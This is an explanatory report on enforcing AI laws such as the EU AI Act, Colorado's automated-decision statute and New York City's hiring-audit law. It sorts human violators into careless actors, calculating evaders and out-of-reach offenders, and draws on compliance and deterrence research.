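# Designing AI rules for careless actors and for deliberate violators

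## Three ways of breaking a rule, and the AI laws that apply

AI regulation puts legal duties on the people and companies that build, sell or use AI systems. Some laws require modest steps, such as keeping records or telling a job applicant that software helped score the application. Others ban whole kinds of product. The law is growing fast. According to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a primer for American lawmakers, there were more than 1,200 AI bills in US state legislatures in 2025, and almost 150 became law.

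Such a law sets out what people should do, but how best to enforce it depends heavily on why someone broke it. A letter explaining the rule may be enough for a developer who had never heard of it. It won't work on a company that read the rule and decided to ignore it, and nobody can send it to a criminal who operates anonymously from abroad. Yet legislatures normally write one rule for all three.

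### One rule and three violators

In July 2026 the European Union amended the AI Act, its general AI law from 2024. Among other changes, the amendment, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), prohibits AI systems that make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent. A company may not put a system on the market if the system's purpose is to make such images. The ban also covers a system with an innocent purpose if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result of its design, users can get them without significant technical modification, and the company has not built in adequate safeguards.

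Suppose three parties break this ban. The first are two friends who run a small photo-retouching app, which they built on an open-weight model (an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run). They never checked whether the app would remove the clothes from a stranger's photo if a customer asked, and it does. The friends have never read the AI Act and would be appalled to learn what their app does. They are careless actors, people who break a rule unintentionally through ignorance, inattention or lack of capacity.

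A larger company sells a similar app. Its lawyers have told the management about the ban, but a filter would cost money and drive away some customers, and the management doubts that any authority will ever test the app. The company calculates the expected penalty by multiplying the fine by the chance of being caught and punished. The penalty is smaller than the revenue, so the company sells the app without a filter. This company is a calculating evader, someone within legal reach who knowingly breaks a rule because it is profitable.

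Out-of-reach offenders break the law knowingly, and the regulator cannot identify, sue or arrest them. The operators of a website that sells only undressed photos are an example. They know that this is illegal where their customers live, but no European authority can find out who they are or bring them to court.

The person in the photo suffers the same injury in each case, but the violators differ in whether they knew they were breaking the rule and whether the regulator can reach them. Reach also depends on which regulator is pursuing them. Police who can trace payments and ask foreign colleagues for an arrest may be able to catch a website operator whom a national AI authority cannot identify. Some offenders are out of reach only because no one with the right powers has pursued them.

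### Kagan and Scholz's three kinds of firm

This way of sorting violators goes back at least to a 1984 essay by the political scientists Robert Kagan and John Scholz, who described three kinds of business that break regulations. The essay is an early work in the research on enforcement and on why firms comply. *The Criminology of Regulation* (Simpson and Van Rooij, 2026) traces much of the founding research in this field to criminologists and to social scientists influenced by criminology.

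Kagan and Scholz's "amoral calculator" breaks the law for profit when the fine it expects is smaller than the gain. They thought inspectors should treat such a firm as the police would, with strict inspection and fines large enough to make violations unprofitable. Their "political citizen" usually obeys the law, partly from respect for it and partly from long-run self-interest, but refuses when it thinks a rule or an inspector's order is unreasonable. With this firm, they thought the inspector should argue, listen and sometimes give way. The "organizationally incompetent" firm wants to comply but fails because managers do not supervise or nobody is responsible for tracking the rules. Here they thought the inspector should act more as a consultant than as police.

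Kagan and Scholz based these descriptions on long interviews with officials and managers. They did not choose their interviewees systematically, and they presented the work as exploratory. Their essay is therefore useful for showing inspectors what to look for, but it cannot be used to estimate what share of firms belongs to each kind, especially among companies that sell AI.

Kagan and Scholz's amoral calculator is the same type as the calculating evader. Their organizationally incompetent firm is a careless actor, though careless actors also include lone hobbyists. They had no type for the out-of-reach offender because they were writing about businesses that an inspector could visit. Such an offender may be as calculating as any company, but reaches a different conclusion because the chance of punishment is close to zero.

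A political citizen breaks a rule because she objects to it. For example, a programmer might give away a chatbot and refuse to add a legally required age check because she regards age checks as surveillance. She knows the rule, so she is not careless, and she is not a calculating evader either, since she gains nothing by breaking it and lists her name and address on her website. Explaining the rule to her again will achieve little, and a bigger fine may only confirm her opinion of the people who wrote it. A statute that separates violators only by whether they acted knowingly will still group her with the company that skipped the filter for money.

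The political citizen can also object lawfully, by suing. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did so in April 2026 when it challenged Colorado's AI law on constitutional grounds. A company that goes to court before a law takes effect has not broken it, and a regulator should not take the lawsuit as a sign of bad faith. An outsider may be unable to tell a political citizen from a calculator when principle and financial interest both favor the objection, as they usually do when a company objects to an expensive rule.

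### The labels describe conduct

The same company can be careless about one rule and evasive about another, so it would be a mistake to label whole companies as one or the other. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which covers automated decisions about such things as jobs, loans and housing, will require an employer that uses hiring software to keep its compliance records for at least three years. The employer will also have to explain the software's role, within thirty days, to each applicant it rejects with the software's help. A staffing agency might delete the records after twelve months because nobody in its IT department has heard of the requirement, but leave out the explanations on purpose because each one invites a request for a human to look at the case again. The agency's carelessness about records and its evasion of the explanation rule need different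 responses.

A violator's conduct can also change over time. The friends with the retouching app are careless until somebody writes to tell them about the ban. If they then leave the app as it is, they become evaders, and if they take it down and reopen it anonymously from another country, they may end up out of reach. Responsive regulation, in which enforcement starts with persuasion and climbs an "enforcement pyramid" of harsher measures when a violator persists, depends on regulators being willing to reclassify violators in this way. Colorado's statute similarly gives violators a cure period in most cases, a fixed time after a notice to fix the violation and avoid a penalty, but lets the attorney general withhold it from anyone who broke the Act knowingly or repeatedly. That test concerns what the company did about this Act rather than its general reputation.

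### Who does what in the supply chain

Curl and Rozenshtein divide the AI supply chain into seven stages: chip designers and manufacturers, cloud companies that rent out computing power, data suppliers, model developers, companies that deploy applications, platforms that complement or enable those applications, and end users. AI statutes put most of their duties on two roles. The provider (called the "developer" in Colorado's statute) develops an AI system or puts it on the market, and the deployer uses the system in its own work. If a software company sells a CV-ranking tool to a hospital that uses it to shortlist nurses, the company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

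The deployer often cannot comply unless the provider has given it enough information about the system. The Colorado Act requires the provider to describe the system's intended uses, its known limitations and the kinds of data used to build it, and to give instructions for use and human review. The hospital uses this material to explain a rejection to a nurse. If the provider sends nothing, the hospital may be unable to explain the rejection properly, through no fault of its own. The Act allows for this by requiring certain details only to the extent that the provider supplied them.

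A company's legal role can also change without anyone noticing, which makes careless violations more likely when one company hands a system to another. Under the EU's AI Act, a firm that turns someone else's system into a high-risk one (used in a sensitive area such as hiring, lending or product safety) becomes its provider, with all of a provider's duties. A small lender that adapts a general-purpose model to score loan applications may still think of itself as a customer. Colorado has a similar provision for anyone who makes an intentional and substantial modification to a system.

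The European amendments of July 2026 require the original provider of an AI system to give the firm that takes over its role as provider documentation, warnings about known limitations and failure modes, and technical access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one. It may have good reasons for such a statement, but it could also make one just to avoid these obligations. A careless firm that then changes the system takes on the provider's duties without receiving the documents.

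Offenders who are out of reach may still depend on lawful businesses, known as intermediaries. A website that sells undressed photos needs a host and a way to take payment, and it may need an app store. A chip seller can also be an intermediary. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that interventions become blunter the further upstream they go. A payment firm can drop one website, but a restriction on chips affects every lawful buyer of that chip.

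### The laws and their status

Six laws supply most of the examples in what follows. They differ in age, and two of them have yet to start.

| Law | Main duties | Status on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, as amended by Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 | Bans certain practices; sets duties for providers and deployers of high-risk systems and for providers of general-purpose models | Applies in stages; amendments in force since 27 July 2026; high-risk duties postponed |
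| Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act | Bars AI systems intended for certain harmful ends, such as encouraging self-harm or unlawful discrimination | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Notices, explanations, records and human review for automated decisions about people | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027; under litigation |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers must have hiring tools audited for bias each year and tell candidates about the tools | City has enforced it since July 2023 |
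| California SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models must publish safety plans and report serious incidents | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar duties for developers of the most powerful models | Signed in December 2025; start date of 1 January 2027 |

The mix of the three groups will differ from law to law. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act bind a handful of very large developers, all of which have lawyers who read statutes, so they are unlikely to break these laws out of simple ignorance. New York City's law and Colorado's apply to ordinary employers. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, points out that Colorado's Act has no exemption for small organisations and also covers nonprofits, whereas California's privacy rules on automated decisions leave out most small businesses. Careless violations should therefore be far more common in Colorado.

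In Europe, the July amendments postponed the duties for high-risk systems, most of which were due to begin in August 2026, and simplified the paperwork for smaller companies. They also added the ban on intimate images, which made the Act stricter for a different set of providers.

In 2024 Colorado passed SB 24-205, the first broad American law on AI, which was meant to prevent discrimination by algorithms. The state never enforced it. xAI sued on 9 April 2026, the US Justice Department joined on xAI's side, and on 14 May the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189. According to *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McDermott, the new Act drops the impact assessments and the duty to prevent discriminatory results, and keeps mainly notices, explanations, correction of data and human review.

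xAI's lawsuit continued after Colorado repealed and replaced the law it challenged. On 27 April a federal magistrate judge had approved an agreement between xAI and Colorado's attorney general to pause enforcement until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which would block the law during the case. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), a briefing from another law firm, quotes the judge's order, which also covers any replacement the legislature enacted in the same session, including SB 26-189. Under the order, the attorney general may not later pursue violations that occurred during the pause.

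The two firms disagree about when xAI had to make its request. Davis Wright Tremaine put the deadline at 11 June 2026. McDermott put it 28 days after the attorney general adopts final rules, which are due by 1 January 2027. On McDermott's reading, the pause could run well past the Act's start date. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, so a calculating evader in Colorado would then have some weeks or months in which the expected penalty for breaking it is zero.

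The attorney general's office has continued its preparations, filing draft rules in August and setting a hearing for 26 October. In a covering letter to a revised draft, it promised to concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects that the promise is not binding and leaves its terms undefined. The objection is fair, but a careless small business can still infer from the promise that it is not the first target. Limited resources may force the office to start with the worst violations anyway. For the 2026–27 budget year, the legislature gave it $46,190 to implement the Act, assuming the work would take 0.4 of one full-time post.

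## Finding out why a rule is being broken

Suppose Colorado's attorney general notices, a few months after the state's AI Act takes effect, that hardly any employers are sending rejected applicants the explanations it requires. The office could mail a plain guide to every employer in the state, or it could sue one of them and publicize the case. The guide would not change the behavior of an employer that is deliberately evading the law. A bakery chain that has never heard of the Act may not hear about the lawsuit either, because companies often take little notice of penalties against others. *Motivating Management* (2005) describes a survey of 233 American firms in eight industries. At least one firm in each industry had recently received a serious penalty for breaking environmental law, yet most respondents did not closely follow or remember such news.

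The office therefore needs to know why employers are silent before it chooses a remedy. It can work through these questions in order:

1. Does the rule cover this party at all?
2. How many violations are missing from the records?
3. Could the party easily have known about the rule, and did it have the staff to follow it?
4. What did it gain by breaking the rule, counting avoided lawsuits as well as saved costs?
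5. Did it hide anything, and how did it respond when somebody got in touch?

Skipping the first two questions makes the answers to the rest unreliable. A company that has no duty to publish can look secretive because it publishes nothing. A regulator that studies only the violators it caught will learn much more about its own inspection habits than about why people break the rule.

*Approaches for Estimating Noncompliance* (1999) describes three methods. A regulator can examine a small part of the population intensively, build a statistical model of detection, or compare estimates from different datasets and models. Intensive examination is the most straightforward, but it also misses violations. In *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection*, Feinstein (1991) studied audits from programs that the US tax authority ran to measure compliance. He estimated that the average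 examiner detected about half of the evasion, and that examiners varied widely in how much they detected. He advised caution about the absolute figure, but if it is roughly right, the data recorded many evaders as honest.

### Toxic releases in Minnesota

The best-known attempt to separate ignorance from evasion concerns pollution reporting. A federal program, the Toxics Release Inventory, requires industrial plants to report each year how much of certain toxic chemicals they release, and the government publishes the figures. *Managerial incentives for compliance with environmental information disclosure programs* (Evans, Gilpatric and colleagues, 2006) cites an estimate by Congress's audit office that about a third of the plants subject to the program failed to report in its early years.

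Companies had an obvious motive to evade reporting, since a company's share price tends to fall when bad environmental news about it comes out. They could also easily have failed to report out of ignorance. According to *Toxics Release Inventory*, an analysis by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an advocacy group critical of the program, firms with ten or more employees must file if they make or process more than 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical in a year, or use 10,000 pounds in some other way. A small metal-plating shop would have to know that the program existed and then add up the chemicals it used that year to learn whether it had to file.

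In *Noncompliance in Environmental Reporting*, Brehm and Hamilton (1996) examined whether ignorance of the requirement or willful evasion better explained why facilities in Minnesota failed to report in 1991. They hypothesized that ignorance was as much a cause as evasion.

Researchers could not simply compare the known violators with all the other plants, because some of the others were violators that no one had caught. Suppose a state has 200 plants and the reporting rule covers 100 of them. Forty of those fail to report, and officials catch twenty. The state's records show twenty violators and 180 plants in good standing, but twenty of the 180 are violators too. If officials mostly visit large plants, large plants will make up most of the list of offenders even if small ones break the rule more often.

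Brehm and Hamilton used a modified version of a method that Feinstein had developed, detection-controlled estimation. The idea in its simplest form is that a plant appears on the list of violators only if several things are all true of it:

P(listed) = P(rule covers the plant) × P(plant violates, if covered) × P(officials detect it, if it violates)

Researchers observe only the left-hand side of the equation. They choose characteristics that might influence each factor on the right, such as plant size, and estimate the factors together by finding the values that make the actual records most probable. Feinstein's original version included only violation and detection. Brehm and Hamilton's model also included coverage, which matters when a plant may have filed no report because it had nothing to report.

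The method works only if something influences one factor and not the others. Otherwise you cannot tell from the data whether, say, small plants are rarely on the list because they obey or because nobody checks them. In *Compliance Bias and Environmental (In)Justice*, Konisky and Reenock (2013) applied the method to air pollution, using the rank of the official who signs off on enforcement in each state. Firms are unlikely to know that rank, so it should affect detection without affecting whether a firm pollutes. They found that plants in Hispanic and in poorer communities were more likely to be serious violators and that regulators were less likely to detect violations there. An agency relying on its own files would have underestimated the problem in the places where it was worst. These findings depend on the assumption that firms don't know the official's rank.

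In Minnesota, the characteristics associated with ignorance explained violations better than those associated with evasion, though Brehm and Hamilton had expected an even split. The violators tended to be small facilities that released or transferred small amounts of toxins. Evans and colleagues add that the firms with the largest sales violated less often. Brehm and Hamilton attribute this to large firms being more likely to employ environmental staff. Subsidiaries of larger companies also violated less, perhaps because the parent company lent them its experts.

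The evidence for ignorance is indirect, since it comes from what kind of firm a violator was. A subsidiary with access to its parent's lawyers is better informed, but Evans and colleagues point out that it can also comply more cheaply, so its good record fits either explanation. They also report that the plants that generated the least hazardous waste violated less often, which Brehm and Hamilton explained by lower compliance costs. That is in some tension with the finding that violators released small amounts of toxins, although generating waste and releasing toxins are different measures. At the least, being small does not always point to ignorance.

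The study also counted only plants that failed to report. A plant that filed a false figure knew about the program and would have passed as compliant, so the most deliberate evaders may be missing from the result. The study is therefore a decent guide to why small businesses miss a cheap duty to file something, such as the notices and records in Colorado's Act, but a poor guide to violations of a rule that forbids a profitable product, where the temptation is much greater.

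### New York's missing audits

Researchers studying Local Law 144, New York City's law on AI hiring and promotion tools, have had trouble with the first question, whether the law covers a given employer. Covered employers must notify candidates and post a summary of a yearly bias audit on their websites. For the audit, an independent auditor compares how the tool treats people of different sexes and races.

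For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for these documents as a job seeker would, in the fall of 2023, a few months after enforcement began. The students spent up to thirty minutes searching each employer's website and its pages on two job sites. Among 391 employers, the researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, and only 11 employers had published both. Even among the 267 employers with openings in the city at the time, the researchers confirmed only 14 reports and 12 notices.

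The law lets employers decide for themselves whether it covers them, so these figures don't show a compliance rate of about 5 percent. A tool falls under the law only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers can therefore use the same software in different ways, and the law will cover only one of them. An outsider who sees only their websites cannot tell which one. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which the public can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't.

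They list seven reasons why an outsider might find nothing. Some involve no violation, as when the employer uses no such tool or sends its notices by email. An employer that has never heard of the law is careless, and so perhaps is one that posted its report where nobody will find it on its website. Another may still be looking for an auditor, since the industry was new at the time. An employer that commissioned an audit, read the results and chose not to publish them is a calculating evader. The employer that uses a tool but has concluded that the law does not cover it is the hardest to classify, because it may be right, honestly mistaken, or glad to have an excuse.

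The researchers also emailed employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Two of the others supplied audits that the students had missed. One company said it used automated tools elsewhere but, to comply with the law, did not use them for jobs in New York. An outsider could not distinguish that company from one that was breaking the law.

Some of the silence appears to be deliberate. The audits report an impact ratio for each group, which is the rate at which the tool selects members of that group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool picks 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.6. Federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a poor ratio and still comply. But publishing it gives useful evidence to anyone who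 wants to sue the employer under other laws.

Of the 386 ratios in the published reports, only nine were below 0.8. If neglect were the only reason audits went unpublished, bad results should be missing about as often as good ones. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market would fall below 0.8, and several said they had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search, and did not reply when the researchers asked about it. This pattern is what one would expect if lawyers were advising clients that a missing audit is safer than a bad one, but it does not prove concealment. The employer that took down its report may have stopped using the tool in New York, and the published ratios may be inaccurate or simply good.

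A longer search had similar results. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published up to November 2024 and found 116, in 44 reports. The audits covered about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, although an industry report found that more than 98 percent of those companies use software to track applicants. That gap doesn't measure violations either, because much of the tracking software may fall outside the law. The city keeps no public collection of audits, and employers or their auditors often replaced old reports with new ones. If last year's audit is missing, the cause may be concealment or a routine update.

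### What the city did not ask

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is better placed than a group of students to find out, but it made little progress. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review that judged the department's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 ineffective. According to *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, the department had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

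Nobody has yet confirmed the 17 potential violations. They included problems with the quality of the audits, the data behind them and the independence of the auditors, according to the consultants Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department had also not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

All 32 companies came from lists that researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had made of companies with published audits, so every one had heard of the law and made some attempt to follow it. Checking them can uncover sloppy or dishonest audits, but it reveals nothing about the much larger number of employers that published none.

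The department relied on complaints for those. The Comptroller's staff tested the system by calling 311, the city's information line, about hiring tools, and 75 percent of the calls never reached the department. The city's staff told one caller to take the complaint to the employer accused of the violation. Few people complained, and the department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread noncompliance. Because most of the test calls failed to get through, the small number of complaints is very weak evidence of how many employers were breaking the law. Applicants would also have struggled to complain about a tool they hadn't been told about.

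The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and closer reviews of audits. Timko and Schmidt report that, citing a lack of resources, it declined to study why complaints were rare or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody complains about. That is understandable, but those recommendations were the most likely to show whether employers were ignorant, evasive or outside the law.

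Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller found that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely uses it. If the Comptroller is right, the department could survey a modest random sample of employers with jobs in the city, including those with nothing on their websites. It could ask which hiring software they use, how much weight they give its output, and whether anyone has audited it. The answers would distinguish most of the seven explanations, though an employer set on evading the law could lie. The department may now be in a better position to try. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), another law firm's briefing, reports that the department has more money and staff and has become more aggressive in general under Commissioner Sam Levine, who came from the Federal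 Trade Commission.

### Gaps that developers leave

Missing documents raise the same difficulty with AI developers. Someone who publishes an open-weight model may not describe its training data or known weaknesses. Someone who copies a dataset may leave out its license, which states what others may do with the data. Either can happen through inattention. A hobbyist may prefer to start on the next model rather than document the last one, and a person who downloads only the data may never read the license. But leaving out the license can also be profitable if it prohibits commercial use.

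The New York ratios suggest that one way to tell carelessness from deliberate violation is to look at the direction of the mistakes. Someone copying records carelessly should leave out permissive licenses about as often as restrictive ones. If a company has complete records for every dataset it may use freely and blanks for the ones that forbid commercial use, carelessness is a poor explanation. Likewise, an empty model page suggests neglect, but a long, polished page that omits only the failed safety tests suggests that somebody chose to leave them out.

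The comparison needs several mistakes, because a single missing license can't show whether the mistakes lean in one direction. It can also make a careless actor look like a deliberate violator, because people tend to skip the parts of a form that take the most work, and describing how a model fails takes more work than naming its size.

### Reading the signs

A regulator will seldom get a confession, so it has to judge from signs like these, and it should have at least two that agree before it treats somebody as an evader. If it relied only on the reply to its letter, for instance, it could mistake a political citizen for a calculator.

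| Sign | Careless actor | Calculating evader | Out-of-reach offender | How the sign can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm size | Small, with no compliance staff | Large enough to have legal advice | Unknown or false | One division of a large firm can overlook a rule, and small firms can cheat; as Evans and colleagues note, expert staff make compliance cheaper as well as better informed |
| Gain from violating | Little, or the firm never noticed it | More than the expected penalty | The violation is the whole business | Careless firms save money too; an evader's main gain may be invisible, such as a lawsuit that never happens |
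| Direction of mistakes | Some help the firm and some hurt it | Nearly all help the firm | All help the offender | People leave the hardest sections blank without any motive; a few mistakes prove nothing |
| Concealment | Evidence in plain view | Bad results missing or taken down | Hidden identity and location | Badly organized websites hide documents; a firm may remove an audit because it stopped using the tool |
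| Response to contact | Asks what to do, then fixes the problem | Delays, disputes coverage, or fixes only what the regulator saw | No reply, or the same service under a new name | "The law does not cover us" may be true; a letter may never reach the right person; an evader may fix a problem quickly because that is cheapest |

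## Working out what a penalty can and cannot deter

Once a regulator has good reason to think that a company broke a rule on purpose, it can ask how large a penalty would have deterred the company. Economists have a standard way of working this out, which fits calculating evaders fairly well and other violators badly.

### The evader's calculation

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treated breaking the law as an ordinary economic choice. People offend if they expect to do better that way than by putting the same time and money into something else. Suppose a company earns Y if it breaks a rule and nobody punishes it. Complying would cost it C. If it violates, it pays a fine F with probability p. The company then ends up with Y − C if it complies and, on average, with Y − pF if it violates, so complying pays when

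C < p × F

The right-hand side is the expected penalty. Dividing both sides by F shows that the regulator needs a chance of punishment above C/F.

In *Making Things Stick*, a review of research on enforcing environmental law, Heyes (1998) applies the same condition to a whole industry. Firms whose compliance costs are below the expected penalty comply, and the others risk being penalized. Raising the expected penalty brings into compliance only the firms whose costs fall between the old level and the new one.

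Under Article 99 of the EU AI Act, the maximum fine for breaching most duties is 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms it is the lower of the two, and the July 2026 amendments extended that concession to somewhat larger companies called small mid-caps. Three percent of turnover reaches 15 million euros only when turnover is 500 million, so for a small firm the cap is in practice always 3 percent.

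Take a firm with 20 million euros in turnover that saves 400,000 by ignoring its duties. The most it can be made to pay is 600,000, so the fine deters it only if the chance of punishment exceeds 400,000/600,000, or two thirds. That is a lot to ask of any regulator. Even tax examiners, by Feinstein's estimate, miss about half of the evasion. The answer changes greatly with the type of firm and the type of rule:

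| Violator, saving 400,000 euros | Maximum fine | Chance of punishment needed |
|---|---|---|
| Firm with 20 million turnover, most duties | 600,000 | 67% |
| The same firm, selling a banned system (7 percent cap) | 1.4 million | 29% |
| The same firm, as provider of a general-purpose model | 15 million | 2.7% |
| Firm with 1 billion turnover, most duties | 30 million | 1.3% |

The third row differs because providers of general-purpose models fall under *Article 101*, as published by the European Commission. The article sets the maximum fine at 3 percent of turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, with no lower cap for small firms. But the Commission must keep its fines proportionate, so it would be unlikely to fine a company with a turnover of 20 million euros the full 15 million.

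All four figures overstate how well the law deters, because they assume that the authority imposes the maximum fine. If the firm in the first row expects half the maximum, or 300,000, it will violate even if punishment is certain, because it saves 400,000. Even the maximum fine will not deter a small firm whose savings exceed 3 percent of its turnover. If the first firm's 400,000 is a yearly saving and the authority takes two years to find the violation, the firm saves 800,000, which is more than its maximum fine of 600,000.

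National authorities may consider the gains from a violation when they set a fine, but the fine cannot exceed the cap. American environmental penalties, by contrast, have two parts as Heyes describes them, one that recovers what the violator gained and one that is purely punitive. A fine built that way always exceeds the gain, but it deters only if violators are caught often enough.

Heyes also points out that the size of a violation depends on how fast the penalty grows with it. A firm that already expects the maximum fine for neglecting half its duties has no financial reason to fulfill the other half. European authorities therefore have a reason to keep fines for small breaches well below the cap, even when the violator could afford more.

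*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) counts reputational loss as well as the fine in calculating what a violator of India's data protection law could lose. In its hypothetical example, a company can spend 100 million rupees a year on compliance or risk a fine of 2.5 billion plus 1 billion in lost reputation. A 3 percent chance of a breach that the authorities detect and punish is enough to make compliance cheaper. Because the penalties are so large relative to the costs, the regulator's capacity to detect violations is what limits deterrence.

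In the European example, losing customers worth 600,000 euros would cut the chance of punishment needed for deterrence from two thirds to one third. How much a regulator can count on such losses depends on the customers. A hospital may well drop a supplier that broke the law on hiring software, but customers of an app that digitally undresses strangers are unlikely to leave over the violation, because it is what they are paying for.

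### Firms that never do the calculation

Nobody weighs a fine against a saving for a rule they haven't heard of. A simple way to include careless firms is to multiply the share of firms that know the rule by the share of those firms that comply:

compliance = share that know the rule × share of those that comply

If 40 percent of firms know the rule and 60 percent of those comply, overall compliance is 24 percent. If harsher fines raise compliance among the informed firms to 80 percent, overall compliance rises to 32 percent. If the regulator instead leaves the fines alone and doubles awareness to 80 percent of firms, overall compliance rises to 48 percent. Even if fines persuaded every informed firm to comply, overall compliance would reach only 40 percent, because the other 60 percent of firms don't know about the rule.

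This comparison assumes that newly informed firms are as willing to comply as those that already knew the rule. They may be less willing, since firms that look for rules are probably more willing to follow them. But informing firms still raises compliance more than the harsher fines do, as long as more than one in five of the newly informed firms comply. The advantage disappears once most firms already know the rule. If awareness starts at 90 percent, informing the rest raises compliance only from 54 to 60 percent, while the harsher fines raise it to 72.

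For out-of-reach offenders, the expected penalty is low because they are unlikely to be punished. If the operators of an anonymous website earn 400,000 euros from it and have a one in a thousand chance of punishment, the fine would have to exceed 400 million euros to deter them, and nobody could collect it. Similarly, according to *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), the US National Institute of Justice's summary of research on ordinary crime, even draconian punishment deters poorly when criminals see only a slim chance of being caught. Raising the maximum fine for such offenders therefore achieves almost nothing.

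### Why firms comply more than they should

If companies calculated this way, many environmental rules would hardly work. The economist Winston Harrington noted in 1988 that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rarely pursued the violations it found, and that its penalties were small compared with the cost of complying. Yet firms complied much of the time. Economists call this the Harrington paradox.

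Heyes lists five possible explanations, including these three. Some managers may care about the environment, though he doubts a firm that gives up profit for conscience will survive against competitors that don't. Managers may overestimate the risk of punishment. They may also fear losses that the studies leave out, such as damage to reputation. Heyes cites an estimate that this damage makes up 86 percent of the penalty for an environmental prosecution in the US.

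Harrington's own explanation was that regulators remember past violations. If a firm with a bad record faces more inspections and larger fines afterwards, a violation costs it more than the immediate fine. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, showed that this result depends heavily on assuming that all firms are identical and that the regulator knows their costs. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested the model in a laboratory and found that people's behavior changed less sharply than it predicts.

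The fifth explanation, which Heyes and Neil Rickman give in *Regulatory Dealing*, is that an agency may tolerate violations at one of a company's plants in return for better compliance at another. A researcher who looked only at the second plant would see a firm obeying a rule that nobody seemed to enforce.

There may be less of a paradox than economists thought. *Firms' Compliance to Environmental Regulation* (Nyborg and Telle, 2006) examines enforcement data from Norway, where the authorities inspected firms less than once a year and seldom fined the violators they found. This lax treatment applied to minor violations, which were common. Serious violations were rarer, and firms that committed them faced a credible threat of harsh punishment, which is roughly what Becker would have predicted. The working-paper version, *A dissolving paradox*, adds that the evidence for the paradox elsewhere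 is thin.

The compliance rates behind the paradox are also suspect because, as in Minnesota, official records count undetected violators as compliant, so recorded compliance rises when regulators stop looking for violations. Heyes cites a 1979 study in which Congress's audit office examined factories and other sites that the EPA had listed as meeting air pollution limits and found that only 3 percent of them did.

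It would therefore be unwise to rely on the paradox and assume that companies will mostly obey a weakly enforced AI rule. A few of the explanations for the paradox could carry over, such as well-known developers' fear for their reputations. Regulators' memory of past violations can't help yet, because the regulators of most AI laws have no past cases.

### What a fine does to the people who hear about it

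In *Enforcement Policy and Corporate Misconduct* (1997), John Scholz reviewed two decades of his own research on deterrence. He and Kagan had described the amoral calculator thirteen years earlier. He at first believed that the economic model explained most of what mattered about compliance, and later came to think that it explained only a small but important part.

One finding that changed Scholz's mind came from inspections by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace safety agency. Plants became safer after the agency penalized them, but the size of the penalty made little difference. Scholz attributes this to busy managers, who overlook risks they would want to fix if they noticed them. In his account, an inspection with a penalty draws their attention to these risks, and they then act because accidents are expensive, while the fine itself is too small to matter.

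If this is right, a small fine works on careless firms mainly by getting their attention. In the two-factor calculation, it raises awareness but barely changes willingness to comply. Scholz limits the finding to the modest fines that agencies normally impose, and he still thinks regulators need very large penalties for recalcitrant companies. A fine too small to deter a calculating evader may therefore still be large enough to alert a careless firm.

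He also warns that a higher fine can change how the enforcers behave. If the legislature doubles the fine for speeding and the police respond by patrolling less, drivers may speed as much as before while the police write fewer tickets. An AI authority with a tiny staff could easily respond to higher fines by inspecting less.

A fine would deter much more if it also frightened companies that were not fined. The survey of 233 American firms mentioned earlier set out to test this. Its final report is *Tracking Deterrent Messages in Environmental Enforcement*, by Kagan, Thornton and Gunningham. The researchers chose eight serious cases. In one, a Denver electroplating firm let metals run into the city's sewers for ten years despite 56 warnings. The firm was fined $250,000 and one of its vice presidents went to jail for a year. The researchers then telephoned the person responsible for environmental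 compliance at other firms in the same state and industry.

Only 42 percent of respondents recognized the case when they heard it described, although 89 percent could remember some company being penalized in the past year or two. Nearly a third could not guess the size of the fine, and 68 percent of those who did guess underestimated it by about a factor of ten. Limited press coverage was part of the reason. In a sample of 40 EPA press releases about penalties, only ten received wide coverage, which seemed to require a fine of more than $4 million or an unusually long prison sentence.

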